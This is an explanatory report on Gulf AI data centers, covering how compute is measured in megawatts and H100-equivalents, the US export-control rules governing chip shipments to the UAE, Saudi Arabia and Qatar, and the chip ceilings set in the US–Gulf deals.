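# AI data centers in the Gulf states: US chip exports, alliance terms and the region's share of world compute by 2030

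## The chips, the companies and the units of measurement

The six Gulf states (Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman) have announced some of the world's largest AI data centers. State-backed companies, mainly in Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Doha, supply the land, the electricity and much of the money. American companies supply the chips, and the US government decides who may buy them. In return, Gulf governments and their funds are investing in American AI companies and in data centers in the United States.

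People make two large claims about these projects. One is that the Gulf states have in effect joined an AI bloc led by Washington. The other is that by 2030 they will host a large share of the world's AI compute, the computing capacity of the specialized chips that train and run AI models. Press releases are a poor guide to either claim because companies announce sites in gigawatts, governments approve chips by the thousand, and researchers compare countries in a different unit. A data center in Abu Dhabi may also be full of chips used by a company in San Francisco.

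### Inside an AI data center

An AI data center houses its computers in tall cabinets called racks. The companies behind Stargate UAE, the first very large AI site in the Gulf, plan to fill it with an Nvidia rack called the GB300 NVL72. Nvidia lists 72 graphics processing units (GPUs) and 36 ordinary processors in each rack. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, but GPUs are also good at doing many simple multiplications at once, which make up most of an AI model's computation. The ordinary processors keep the GPUs supplied with data. Fast network switches connect the racks so that thousands of chips can work on one job. *Nvidia's newest top-tier AI supercomputers deployed for the first time*, a Tom's Hardware article on an early installation in the United States, reports that these racks draw so much power that they need liquid cooling.

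The rest of the site supplies the racks with power and cooling. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements, looks for three features that distinguish a data center from a warehouse: rows of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators (usually diesel), and an electrical substation. A site costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computer power, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, including $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. Imported hardware therefore makes up roughly two thirds of the cost, and a Gulf state with cheap land and fast construction can save on the other third.

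These machines are used to train AI models and to run them. In training, thousands of chips work together on one job for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. The chips must constantly exchange results, so they need to be close together on a very fast network, but their distance from customers hardly matters. Running a finished model to answer requests is called inference. An operator can spread inference over many sites, and for some uses it helps to be near the customer. The two kinds of work now overlap, because much of today's training consists of running a model on tasks and having it learn from the results.

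ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* describes a study by Oxford researchers who found AI chips in the public cloud in 33 countries, 24 of which had infrastructure for training. Those 24 vary greatly in scale. Frontier compute, the large modern clusters that companies use to train or run the most capable models, is a much smaller category than data centers with AI chips.

### Megawatts, chips and H100-equivalents

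Electricity is the measure that companies use most. IT power is the electricity, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), that a data center can supply to its computers, leaving out cooling and other overhead. Total facility power includes that overhead. Epoch AI gets from one to the other with a ratio known as peak PUE (power usage effectiveness):

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Epoch AI assumes that the ratio of facility power to computer power is 1.2 for hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and 1.4 for everyone else. At 1.4, a site with one gigawatt of facility power has only about 0.7 GW for its computers, so it matters which of the two figures a company has announced. Both figures are capacities, and Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

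Megawatts measure what goes into the chips. For what comes out, researchers convert every chip into a number of Nvidia H100s, the chip that dominated AI work in 2023 and 2024. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the peak speed of one H100 at 8-bit arithmetic, the coarse, fast number format that most of the largest training runs use. That speed is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so:

H100e = number of chips × peak speed per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

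In its data sheets, Nvidia usually advertises the speed a chip reaches with "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. Most training runs do not use it, so Epoch AI halves the advertised figure.

The first phase of Stargate UAE illustrates the conversion from megawatts to chips and H100e. The companies gave its size as 200 MW but did not publish a number of servers. The Times of Israel's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* cites an estimate from the market analysis firm TrendForce that one GB300 rack draws about 140 kilowatts. At that rate, 200 MW would power about 1,400 racks, or about 100,000 chips at 72 GPUs a rack. Nvidia advertises 720 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second for the whole rack. Half of that, divided among 72 chips, is 5 × 10¹⁵ each, or about 2.5 times an H100. The 100,000 chips therefore come to about 253,000 H100e, which is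 also the figure in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*.

| The first phase of Stargate UAE, measured as | Amount |
|---|---|
| IT power | 200 MW |
| Total facility power, at a peak PUE of 1.4 | 280 MW |
| GB300 racks | about 1,400 |
| Nvidia GB300 chips (GPUs) | about 100,000 |
| H100-equivalents | about 253,000 |
| Capital cost, by Epoch AI's estimate | $7.6 billion |

None of these numbers is exact. TrendForce's calculation assigns all 200 MW to the racks. Epoch AI normally allows another 14 percent for other computing equipment, in which case the same power would run only about 90,000 chips. When Epoch AI has to estimate a site's IT power from its cooling equipment, it expects to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. The table's figures are also for a full building. On November 23, 2026, Epoch AI still listed the site's current compute as zero, and according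 to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, the first two buildings are complete but only now entering commissioning.

The number of H100e per megawatt also depends on how new the chips are. Epoch AI projects that Stargate UAE will reach 1 GW in early 2028 with 2.02 million H100e. That is five times the power of the first phase but eight times the computing, because the later buildings should get newer, more efficient chips. Converting a 2030 gigawatt target to H100e at today's ratio will therefore give too low a figure, and comparing two countries by megawatts alone will overstate the relative computing capacity of the one with older chips.

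Chip counts can be ambiguous because Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" combines two GPUs with one ordinary processor, so a rack of 72 GPUs contains 36 superchips. In Epoch AI's experience, people in the industry who refer to 50,000 "GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 GPUs, but a reader who confuses GPUs with superchips could misjudge the size of an export deal by a factor of two.

H100e is the best unit for comparing countries. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world total at more than 15 million H100e at the start of 2026. However, the unit measures only theoretical peak performance for one type of arithmetic. It leaves out memory and networking, which also affect how much useful work a cluster does, and operators often run finished models in other number formats.

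### Hosting, owning and using

An AI data center, the owner of its chips and the users of those chips can be in three different countries. For example, an American cloud company could put its own chips in a rented hall in Saudi Arabia and sell the computing time to a bank in India. The bank would need only an internet connection to use the chips, an arrangement that export lawyers call remote access.

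Stargate UAE is in Abu Dhabi, and its user is OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT. Epoch AI says the owner of the chips is probably G42, an Emirati company, but reports of the export agreements don't make clear whether G42 or the American cloud company Oracle will acquire them. A data center's owner and user can also differ inside the United States. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, as the owner of the Colossus 1 data center and its rival Anthropic as the user.

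The answer to almost every question about the Gulf depends on which of the three one counts. All of Stargate UAE is Gulf compute by location, but nearly all of it may be American by use. Location is much the easiest to establish, because satellites can photograph buildings, while contracts between AI companies and their landlords are often secret. National shares of world compute are therefore usually measured by location, so a large Gulf share would not mean that Gulf companies could use that compute.

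The fourth party is the operator, the company that runs the data center or sells the cloud service on it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examines who operates 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. American companies ran only 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent of the total by investment value, and 56 percent by value among projects with a reported AI purpose. The study found no operator for projects worth 36 percent of the total, so the true American share may well be higher. Its data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the big Gulf announcements, and it uses investment as a stand-in for computing capacity. Even as a rough estimate, the result undercuts the idea that a country gains control of its computing by having the data center at home.

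### The supply chain and the reach of US law

Nvidia designs its chips but owns no factories for making them. Its *2026 Annual Report* lists Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung as makers of the silicon wafers; SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as memory suppliers; and Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among the contractors that assemble, test and package the finished products. Server makers such as Dell sell complete racks. Nvidia is adding suppliers in the United States and Latin America, but the supply chain runs mainly through Asia, so a rack bound for Abu Dhabi may never pass through the United States.

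US export regulations can apply to chips made abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, sets the conditions in its *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*. A foreign-made item is covered if it is the direct product of specified technology or software, or if it comes from a plant, or a major component of a plant, that is itself such a product. To determine whether the sale of a covered item needs a license, the exporter must check what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what.

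That check became a serious hurdle for the Gulf in October 2023, when the US government began requiring licenses to ship Nvidia's advanced AI chips to a list of countries that included Saudi Arabia and the UAE. BIS has since exempted some named recipients in the UAE. American control is firmest at export, because companies cannot legally ship the chips without permission.

The US keeps some control over the chips after delivery. Licenses can carry conditions on how the customer installs, maintains and uses them, and Nvidia warns its shareholders that such conditions can be burdensome enough to put customers off. A state may also claim authority over its nationals abroad, including corporations. Richardson and colleagues argue that this makes an American operator a legal "hook" into a foreign data center, because the US government could order the operator to keep records, check what customers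 are doing or cut them off. The same principle applies to an American user such as OpenAI.

A legal claim is weaker than possession, though. The host government also has authority over the building, and it controls the police and the power lines. If the two governments fell out, much would depend on the operator, and an Emirati operator would be in a very different position from an American one. In either case, Washington would keep strong leverage because sites grow in stages and chips age quickly. It could threaten to refuse the next shipment to influence how chips already delivered are treated.

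### The Gulf companies and funds

In the UAE, most of the activity runs through Abu Dhabi and G42, a technology company. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al-Nahyan, a brother of Abu Dhabi's ruler, formed G42 in 2018, according to *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026). Alexander treats it as a private company, while *AI, the Gulf, and the US* (Soliman, 2026) calls it the country's "sovereign AI champion". Both descriptions are fair, since Sheikh Tahnoon is also the UAE's national security adviser. Microsoft has held a minority stake in G42 since 2024.

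Core42 is the G42 subsidiary that sells cloud computing. Khazna, which belongs to G42 and MGX, builds and runs data centers. It is the largest data center company in the region and operates most of the UAE's data centers.

MGX is an investment company that G42 and Mubadala set up in 2024, when AI needed more capital than G42 could raise alone. Mubadala is one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, which are state funds that invest a country's surplus, here mostly from oil and gas. MGX aims to build a $100 billion portfolio. It bought a stake in OpenAI in October 2024, so Abu Dhabi has money in the Stargate UAE building, probably in the chips, and in the company that will use them.

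Saudi Arabia has a simpler structure. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain in May 2025 as the AI subsidiary of the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Humain took over a government agency's Arabic language model and later merged with the AI arm of Aramco, the national oil company. It is now responsible for most of the large data centers the kingdom has announced.

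Qatar came last, when its sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), launched Qai in December 2025 to invest in AI infrastructure at home and abroad. The QIA was already a substantial investor in American AI, with stakes in Anthropic and Musk's xAI.

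## How US export rules decide who in the Gulf may receive AI chips

Whether a shipment of AI chips to the Gulf needs a US license depends on the country it goes to, the company that receives it and, since November 2026, the customers who will use the chips over the internet. BIS introduced these tests at different times, mostly with China in mind, and the combined results are sometimes odd. For example, Microsoft can send any number of Nvidia's best chips to its subsidiary in Abu Dhabi without a license, but would need one to send a single rack to Riyadh.

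### The license requirement of 2023

BIS assigns countries to Country Groups, which determine how strictly it treats exports to each one. Group A is for partners, and those in column A:5 get the most generous treatment. Group D is for countries that raise US concerns, with a column for each concern: D:1 for national security, D:2 for nuclear technology, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for arms embargoes. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2011) lists Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait and Oman under both D:3 and D:4. The UAE was also listed under both until July 2026.

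The first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, were aimed at China. BIS announced a much wider version on October 17, 2023, which took effect on November 17, according to Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions* (2023). Exporters now needed a license to send advanced chips to any country in groups D:1 (national security), D:4 (missile technology) or D:5 (arms embargoes), as BIS later recounted in *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*. The Gulf states were covered because they were in D:4, though they were not in D:1 or D:5. It seems unlikely that missiles were the main concern. D:4 was an existing list that included the Gulf, a region through which chips might reach China. BIS exempted countries that were also in A:5 or A:6, so the requirement did not cover Israel, which is in both D:4 and A:6.

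The same rules introduced an ownership test. A company needs a license to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. China is in the embargoed group, D:5, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the controls by opening an office in Dubai. BIS also adopted a presumption of denial for Macau and the embargoed countries, of which there were then 22, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The Gulf states did not face that presumption, so an application for Abu Dhabi or Riyadh had a fair chance, but US officials still had to approve it.

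In 2024 BIS extended its Validated End User program to data centers. Under this program, BIS vets a foreign recipient once and then lets exporters ship to that recipient without individual licenses.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its end

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to replace this patchwork with a worldwide system. In January 2025, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided countries into three tiers. The top tier consisted of 18 allies and partners, whose companies could get chips with few obstacles (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the exceptions made for them). The bottom tier consisted of the arms-embargoed countries and Macau. All other countries, including the six Gulf states, were in the middle tier, and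 Export Compliance Daily reported that the rule would cap the number of chips each middle-tier country could import.

BIS expressed the cap in total processing performance (TPP), its own measure of computing power. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100:

TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The Diffusion Rule's basic national cap for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE should have about 253,000 H100 equivalents, five times as much. Sites that large were still possible, but they needed a separate authorization for data centers that met strict security conditions, and large American cloud companies were the most likely to get one. The rule would therefore have made the Gulf's biggest projects depend on foreign operators, which gave Gulf governments good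 reason to dislike it.

On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Exporters were to comply with most of its provisions from May 15. Industry and US allies had been protesting against the rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the American law firm Morrison Foerster.

But BIS kept the rule on the books for another 18 months. The most powerful AI chips still formally needed a license for every destination, but BIS enforced the requirement only for the old D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries and for companies with parent companies from China or other embargoed countries. Some exporters were unsure whether even the ownership test still applied. Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* explains that BIS had received questions about this. BIS answered on May 31,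 2026 that the test dated from 2023, before the Diffusion Rule, and had been in force all along.

When the Diffusion Rule ended, the United States went back to licensing chip exports to the Gulf case by case. The regulations no longer set national caps, but they also guaranteed no particular number of chips, and each approval could carry its own maximum and conditions. In November 2025, for example, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. Earlier that day, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips (Hancock 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*), so its license covered about 6 percent of the planned purchase.

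### The UAE rule of July 2026

The UAE got better terms than its neighbors on July 10, 2026, when BIS moved it from the restrictive Country Groups D:3 and D:4 to the favorable group A:5. In *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, published in the Federal Register, BIS cited the country's status as a US Major Defense Partner since September 2024, its help in the war with Iran, its export control system and its investments in the United States, which BIS valued at over $1 trillion.

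The promotion is unusual. The UAE belongs to none of the four international groups, corresponding to columns A:1 to A:4, whose members coordinate their export controls, as Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* notes. BIS normally trusts an A:5 country as a whole, but in the UAE it trusts specific recipients, named in a new list called Supplement No. 8.

The list governs both license-free delivery of AI chips and the use of License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a standing permission to ship certain military items, satellites and industrial goods without applying for a license. A country that moves from Country Group D:4 to A:5 would normally drop out of the chip controls altogether. For the most powerful chips, BIS stated that it would continue to enforce the license requirement in the UAE. For a less powerful class, it added the UAE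 to the regulation by name.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a license? | License Exception STA? | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX | No, but BIS intends to review license applications favorably | No | – |
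| Any other company | No, unless BIS adds it to the list | No, unless BIS adds it to the list | – |

National Law Review (2026) corrects some press reports that presented the change as license-free trade with the UAE. A private hospital in Dubai that wants a rack of GB300s is in much the same position as before. BIS's approval of government agencies also excludes state-owned corporations, so Mubadala, for instance, does not qualify by being owned by Abu Dhabi. The list does not include Khazna or Anthropic either.

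Both the ultimate consignee (the party abroad that finally receives the goods) and every end user must be approved, but the purchaser and any intermediaries need not be. If G42 takes delivery of a rack to hand it to an unapproved Emirati firm, the exporter needs a license.

A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. This process is fast and leaves out the Departments of Defense and Energy, which help review ordinary export licenses. BIS did not promise this deadline to applicants elsewhere in the Gulf.

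G42 and Core42's approval expires automatically on April 6, 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If they have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply through the ordinary 30-day process to stay on the list. BIS did not explain what becoming a US company would involve. It could mean a new place of incorporation, a new headquarters or new owners, and these would have very different consequences for G42, which the UAE's national security adviser founded. Applying again looks easier, but G42 would have to do so by early March to be sure of an answer in time.

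MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company, received a weaker commitment. In a statement of policy in the rule's introduction, BIS says it "intends to favorably review" license applications that involve MGX and the export of semiconductors and servers to the UAE. MGX is not listed in Supplement No. 8, so each export still needs a license, and BIS could change this policy without amending the regulations.

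BIS expected the whole package to save exporters about 50 license applications a year and put the paperwork savings at $950. The number of applications is a poor guide to the rule's importance, since one chip license can cover tens of thousands of GPUs. According to Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE*, the new license exceptions also reduce the number of cases in which Emirati investors must notify the US committee that screens foreign investments.

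The August 26, 2026 edition of BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* no longer lists the UAE in Group D, but it still lists Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Oman there, under D:3 and D:4. BIS announced no change to Saudi Arabia's or Qatar's status when it issued its next major rule in November. Both countries remain under the 2023 license requirement, and neither has an equivalent of Supplement No. 8.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

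All of these rules dealt with the delivery of hardware. A Chinese company that could not be shipped a chip without a license could still legally rent the same chips in someone else's data center. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS issued an opinion in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed it in 2014.

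On November 16, 2026, BIS filed *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule to close most of this gap. It took effect three days later as an interim final rule, so it applies during the public comment period, which ends on January 19, 2027. The text uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier rules used "AI", because an executive order now prescribes those words. In its press release, BIS (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

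The main provision, the new § 744.24, requires an exporter to get a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the data center will provide a "significant" volume of computing to companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau. As in the 2023 ownership test, a company counts as being from one of these places if its headquarters or ultimate parent is there. The new limit can therefore apply to a data center in Abu Dhabi or Frankfurt because of its customers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) wrongly describes the provision as a limit on data centers located in embargoed countries, but exports to those were already controlled.

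"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. Dividing by the H100's 15,832 gives about 760 H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

That is no more than about 300 GB300s, or roughly four of the 1,400 racks in the first phase of Stargate UAE. A data center can reach the threshold on its own or together with others linked to it. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as one system. An operator therefore can't avoid the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's work across several connected facilities. A customer who rents small amounts from several unrelated operators might still avoid it.

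The control still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data center buys chips for local banks and two years later starts renting a thousand of them to a Chinese AI company, its owner or operator must then get a license, even if that owner or operator took no part in the original export. Data centers that were already serving such customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to get a license if they want to continue, or else "face future export restrictions". BIS will judge applications case by case. It made an exception for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show their users, so a Chinese video app could still rent chips in the Gulf for that purpose.

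BIS also requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers thoroughly. They must check whether anyone from an embargoed country or Macau owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. A cloud company will have to find out who ultimately owns a customer with a Dubai address, not just where the customer is registered. The regulation leaves open whether companies can do this reliably.

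BIS also began requiring licenses to export advanced chips to five more countries because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion": Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters or parents can still receive chips in these countries without a license if the exporter reports the transaction. BIS did not extend that exemption to Saudi Arabia or Qatar, so an American cloud company can now get chips into Malaysia more easily than into Saudi Arabia.

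The Gulf states are still exposed to the rule in two ways. First, BIS warned that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and listed the possible penalties: import restrictions, new license requirements, a lower status in the export control system and sanctions on individual companies. The UAE has the most status to lose because it has just reached A:5. Second, the rule applies even to approved entities, because the November control is in part 744 of the regulations, and BIS specified in July that being listed in Supplement No. 8 does not override that part's end-use and end-user controls. G42 and Microsoft can therefore lose their license-free access for a particular shipment because of the customers they plan to serve.

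In the same document, BIS deleted the Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement and restored the older one for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The regulations themselves now require licenses again for chip exports to Saudi Arabia and Qatar, where the requirement had rested on BIS's choice of what to enforce. BIS described the license requirement for the five new countries as an addition to current requirements, so the arrangement for the UAE continues. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept one part of the Diffusion Rule, the worldwide scope of the foreign-direct product rule for advanced chips, so chips made in Taiwan fall under US law wherever they are shipped.

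### Four shipments

Suppose an American server maker has orders for 1,000 GB300 chips, equivalent to about 2,500 H100s, from four customers in the Gulf. The chips are in the most tightly controlled class, so the exporter has to check the destination, recipient and use for each order.

G42 wants its 1,000 chips delivered to Abu Dhabi. BIS enforces the license requirement in the UAE except for approved entities. G42 is on the approved list, so if it will use the chips itself, the consignee and the end user are both approved. The exporter then checks which customers G42 will serve. If G42 plans to rent more than about 300 of the chips to a Chinese AI company, the November rule applies and the exporter needs a license. Otherwise the exporter can ship the chips without one. Supplement No. 8 sets no maximum number of chips, although the US and UAE governments may have agreed on one elsewhere. The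 same order on April 7, 2027 would need a license unless G42 had kept its place on the list. BIS has not ordered G42 to give up chips that arrive before then, so losing approval would first affect new deliveries.

Humain's order is for Riyadh. Saudi Arabia is in D:4 and not in A:5, so the chips need a license whoever receives them. Humain cannot apply to join Supplement No. 8, which covers only recipients in the UAE. The exporter must check whether an existing license covers another 1,000 chips. The November 2025 approval was for up to 35,000 GB300-equivalents, which is enough for this order if Humain has not used it up, but far short of the 600,000 chips it said it wanted. For anything more, the exporter must apply again and wait. Having an American partner does not remove the license requirement. Hancock describes a 500 MW data center that Elon Musk announced with Humain, but X.AI's status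 as an approved entity in the UAE does not apply in Saudi Arabia. If Humain later rents the chips to Chinese companies above the threshold, it will need a further license for the change of use.

The third customer is Microsoft's subsidiary in Abu Dhabi. Its parent is on the list of approved American companies, and the approval covers subsidiaries and does not expire. The exporter can therefore ship the chips without a license, and can also use License Exception STA for thermal imaging cameras and other security equipment that the data center needs. Anthropic, which BIS did not list, could rent computing from Microsoft in Abu Dhabi, but to receive its own chips there it would first have to ask BIS for approval, or its supplier would need a license. Both listed and unlisted American operators must also check their customers for Chinese ownership.

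The last order comes from a software firm in Dubai with a Chinese parent. The UAE's new status matters little here, because the parent is headquartered in a D:5 country and the firm therefore needs a license wherever it is. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) summarizes the BIS guidance that confirmed this. The firm is unlikely to get a license for a GB300. BIS eased its policy for users in China and Macau in January 2026, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), but only for chips up to about the level of the H200, an older and much slower Nvidia model.

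The Dubai firm could instead rent 1,000 GB300s from a neighbor's data center. Until November 2026, the industry understood BIS's opinions to allow this. Now the data center would need a license to provide 1,000 chips, though it could provide 200 without one if it had no other customers from embargoed countries. Some operators may also face trouble over past business, because the new rule contains what Morrison Foerster calls "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments of this kind. The firm may already own controlled chips. BIS's guidance from May allowed genuine data center operators to keep using and servicing theirs, but only "until further notice", according to Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*.

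### What Congress could change

The executive branch made all these rules under powers Congress gave it in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It made the UAE rule and the November rule without first consulting the public, and it could reverse them the same way. A statute would last longer, and members of both parties want one. Three bills had not yet become law when Hancock reported on them on November 18, 2026.

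The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries, somewhat as it can with arms sales. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location. The MATCH Act would press allies to control chipmaking machines as strictly as the United States does. The Chip Security Act would affect the Gulf most directly, since its location checks would also apply to chips in Abu Dhabi, while the other two bills are mainly about China.

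Supporters want to attach the bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense policy bill that Congress passes every year. Lawmakers often add measures to it that might not get a vote on their own. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, called on Congress in mid-November to pass the chip bills. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, asked for chip export controls in the defense bill.

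Nvidia had been the most prominent seller of AI chips to the Gulf, and Jensen Huang, its chief executive, had dealt with the region's rulers in person. US lawmakers had warned that exported chips could end up in China.

Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the November rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal probably hastened the release of a rule that was already well advanced, since a 132-page regulation takes more than a few days to write and the Wiley alert calls it "long-awaited". The rule may also have made new laws seem less urgent, because it deals with remote access, one of the best-known gaps. Moolenaar welcomed it as an "important step" in the House Select Committee on the CCP's statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

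Congress has little direct power over individual shipments because the executive branch issues the licenses, as a comment in Hancock's article points out, but Congress wrote the law under which BIS issues them and can amend it. The nearer risk for the Gulf is probably a change of attitude in Washington. Humain depends on officials' willingness to sign further licenses, and G42 will need a favorable decision by April unless it becomes an American company. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the existing deals rest on agreements between governments and should survive Huang's departure, though with less momentum. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, expects Nvidia to honor its contracts in the Gulf, focus more on compliance and announce fewer new deals.

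## What Washington promised the Gulf governments and what they gave in return

Washington has mainly promised to let American companies sell the Gulf states advanced chips, up to a certain number and at full price. In return, Gulf governments have pledged to invest in the United States and offered political and military cooperation. The UAE has the most generous terms and has given the most.

### The chip ceilings

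A chip ceiling is the largest number of chips that a deal or license allows. Buyers can order fewer, and deliveries may come much later. The table's conversion to H100-equivalents assumes every chip is an Nvidia GB300.

| Deal | Chip ceiling | Recipients | Period | H100e | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–UAE framework, May 2025 | 500,000 a year | 100,000 for G42, 400,000 for US companies | From 2025 to 2027 or 2030 | 1.26 million a year | Press reports citing unnamed officials and insiders |
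| US authorization, November 2025 | 35,000 GB300-equivalents | G42 | Not stated | 88,000 | US government |
| US authorization, November 2025 | 35,000 GB300-equivalents | Humain | Not stated | 88,000 | US government |
| US–Qatar deal, November 2026 | 300,000 | 100,000 for Qai, 200,000 for sites run by US companies | Through 2028 | 758,000 | US government |

The largest figure, for chip sales to the UAE, is also the least official, since it comes from press reports of a draft deal. *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) reported on May 13, 2025 that the draft ran to 2027, with a fifth of the chips for G42 and the rest for American companies building in the UAE. Two days later, Malay Mail (2025) gave the same annual quantities but said the deal might last until 2030, which would raise the total from 1.5 million chips over three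 years to 3 million over six.

Both governments published summaries of the framework, but neither summary gives a number of chips. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) describes a 1 GW data center as the first part of a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, and mentions a joint working group to monitor progress. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says the campus's computing is reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the department described the framework as final and said the UAE's new license-free access was consistent with it. BIS set no maximum in the July regulation, so if the annual ceiling is still in the final version, it is an understanding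 between the two governments.

David Sacks, the White House adviser who worked on the deal, said that American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of the chips. That fits the reported split, but which share a site's chips count toward depends on who buys them. The first phase of Stargate UAE needs about 100,000 chips. If G42 buys them, that project uses up G42's share for a year. If Oracle buys them, they count toward the American share, and G42 can order another 100,000 for other projects.

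Approvals came slowly at first. BIS issued the first licenses under the framework in the autumn of 2025, for several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, but The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025) reports that none were for G42. The Commerce Department authorized 35,000 chips for G42 in November. A Middle East Institute memo from January 2026 calls that number modest, since a 1 GW data center takes roughly 500,000. At that rate, 35,000 chips would fill about 70 MW, or a third of Stargate UAE's first phase. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* reports that in May 2026, a year after the framework, the Emirati ambassador in Washington confirmed the delivery of a first batch of advanced Nvidia chips, but it does not give the batch's size. G42 has not needed a license since July, so it is no longer limited to the 35,000 chips.

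Saudi Arabia has no reported annual quota, and the large numbers in the Saudi news are company plans. In May 2025, Nvidia agreed to ship 18,000 GB300s to Humain, according to *Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and others strike deals with Saudi Arabia's Humain*. The November authorization would cover almost twice that number. Humain's later figure of 600,000 is harder to interpret. The statement SpaceDaily quotes refers to Nvidia's "latest AI infrastructure technologies" over three years, and also mentions Humain's expansion into data centers in the United States. Some of the 600,000 may therefore stay there and not need an export license.

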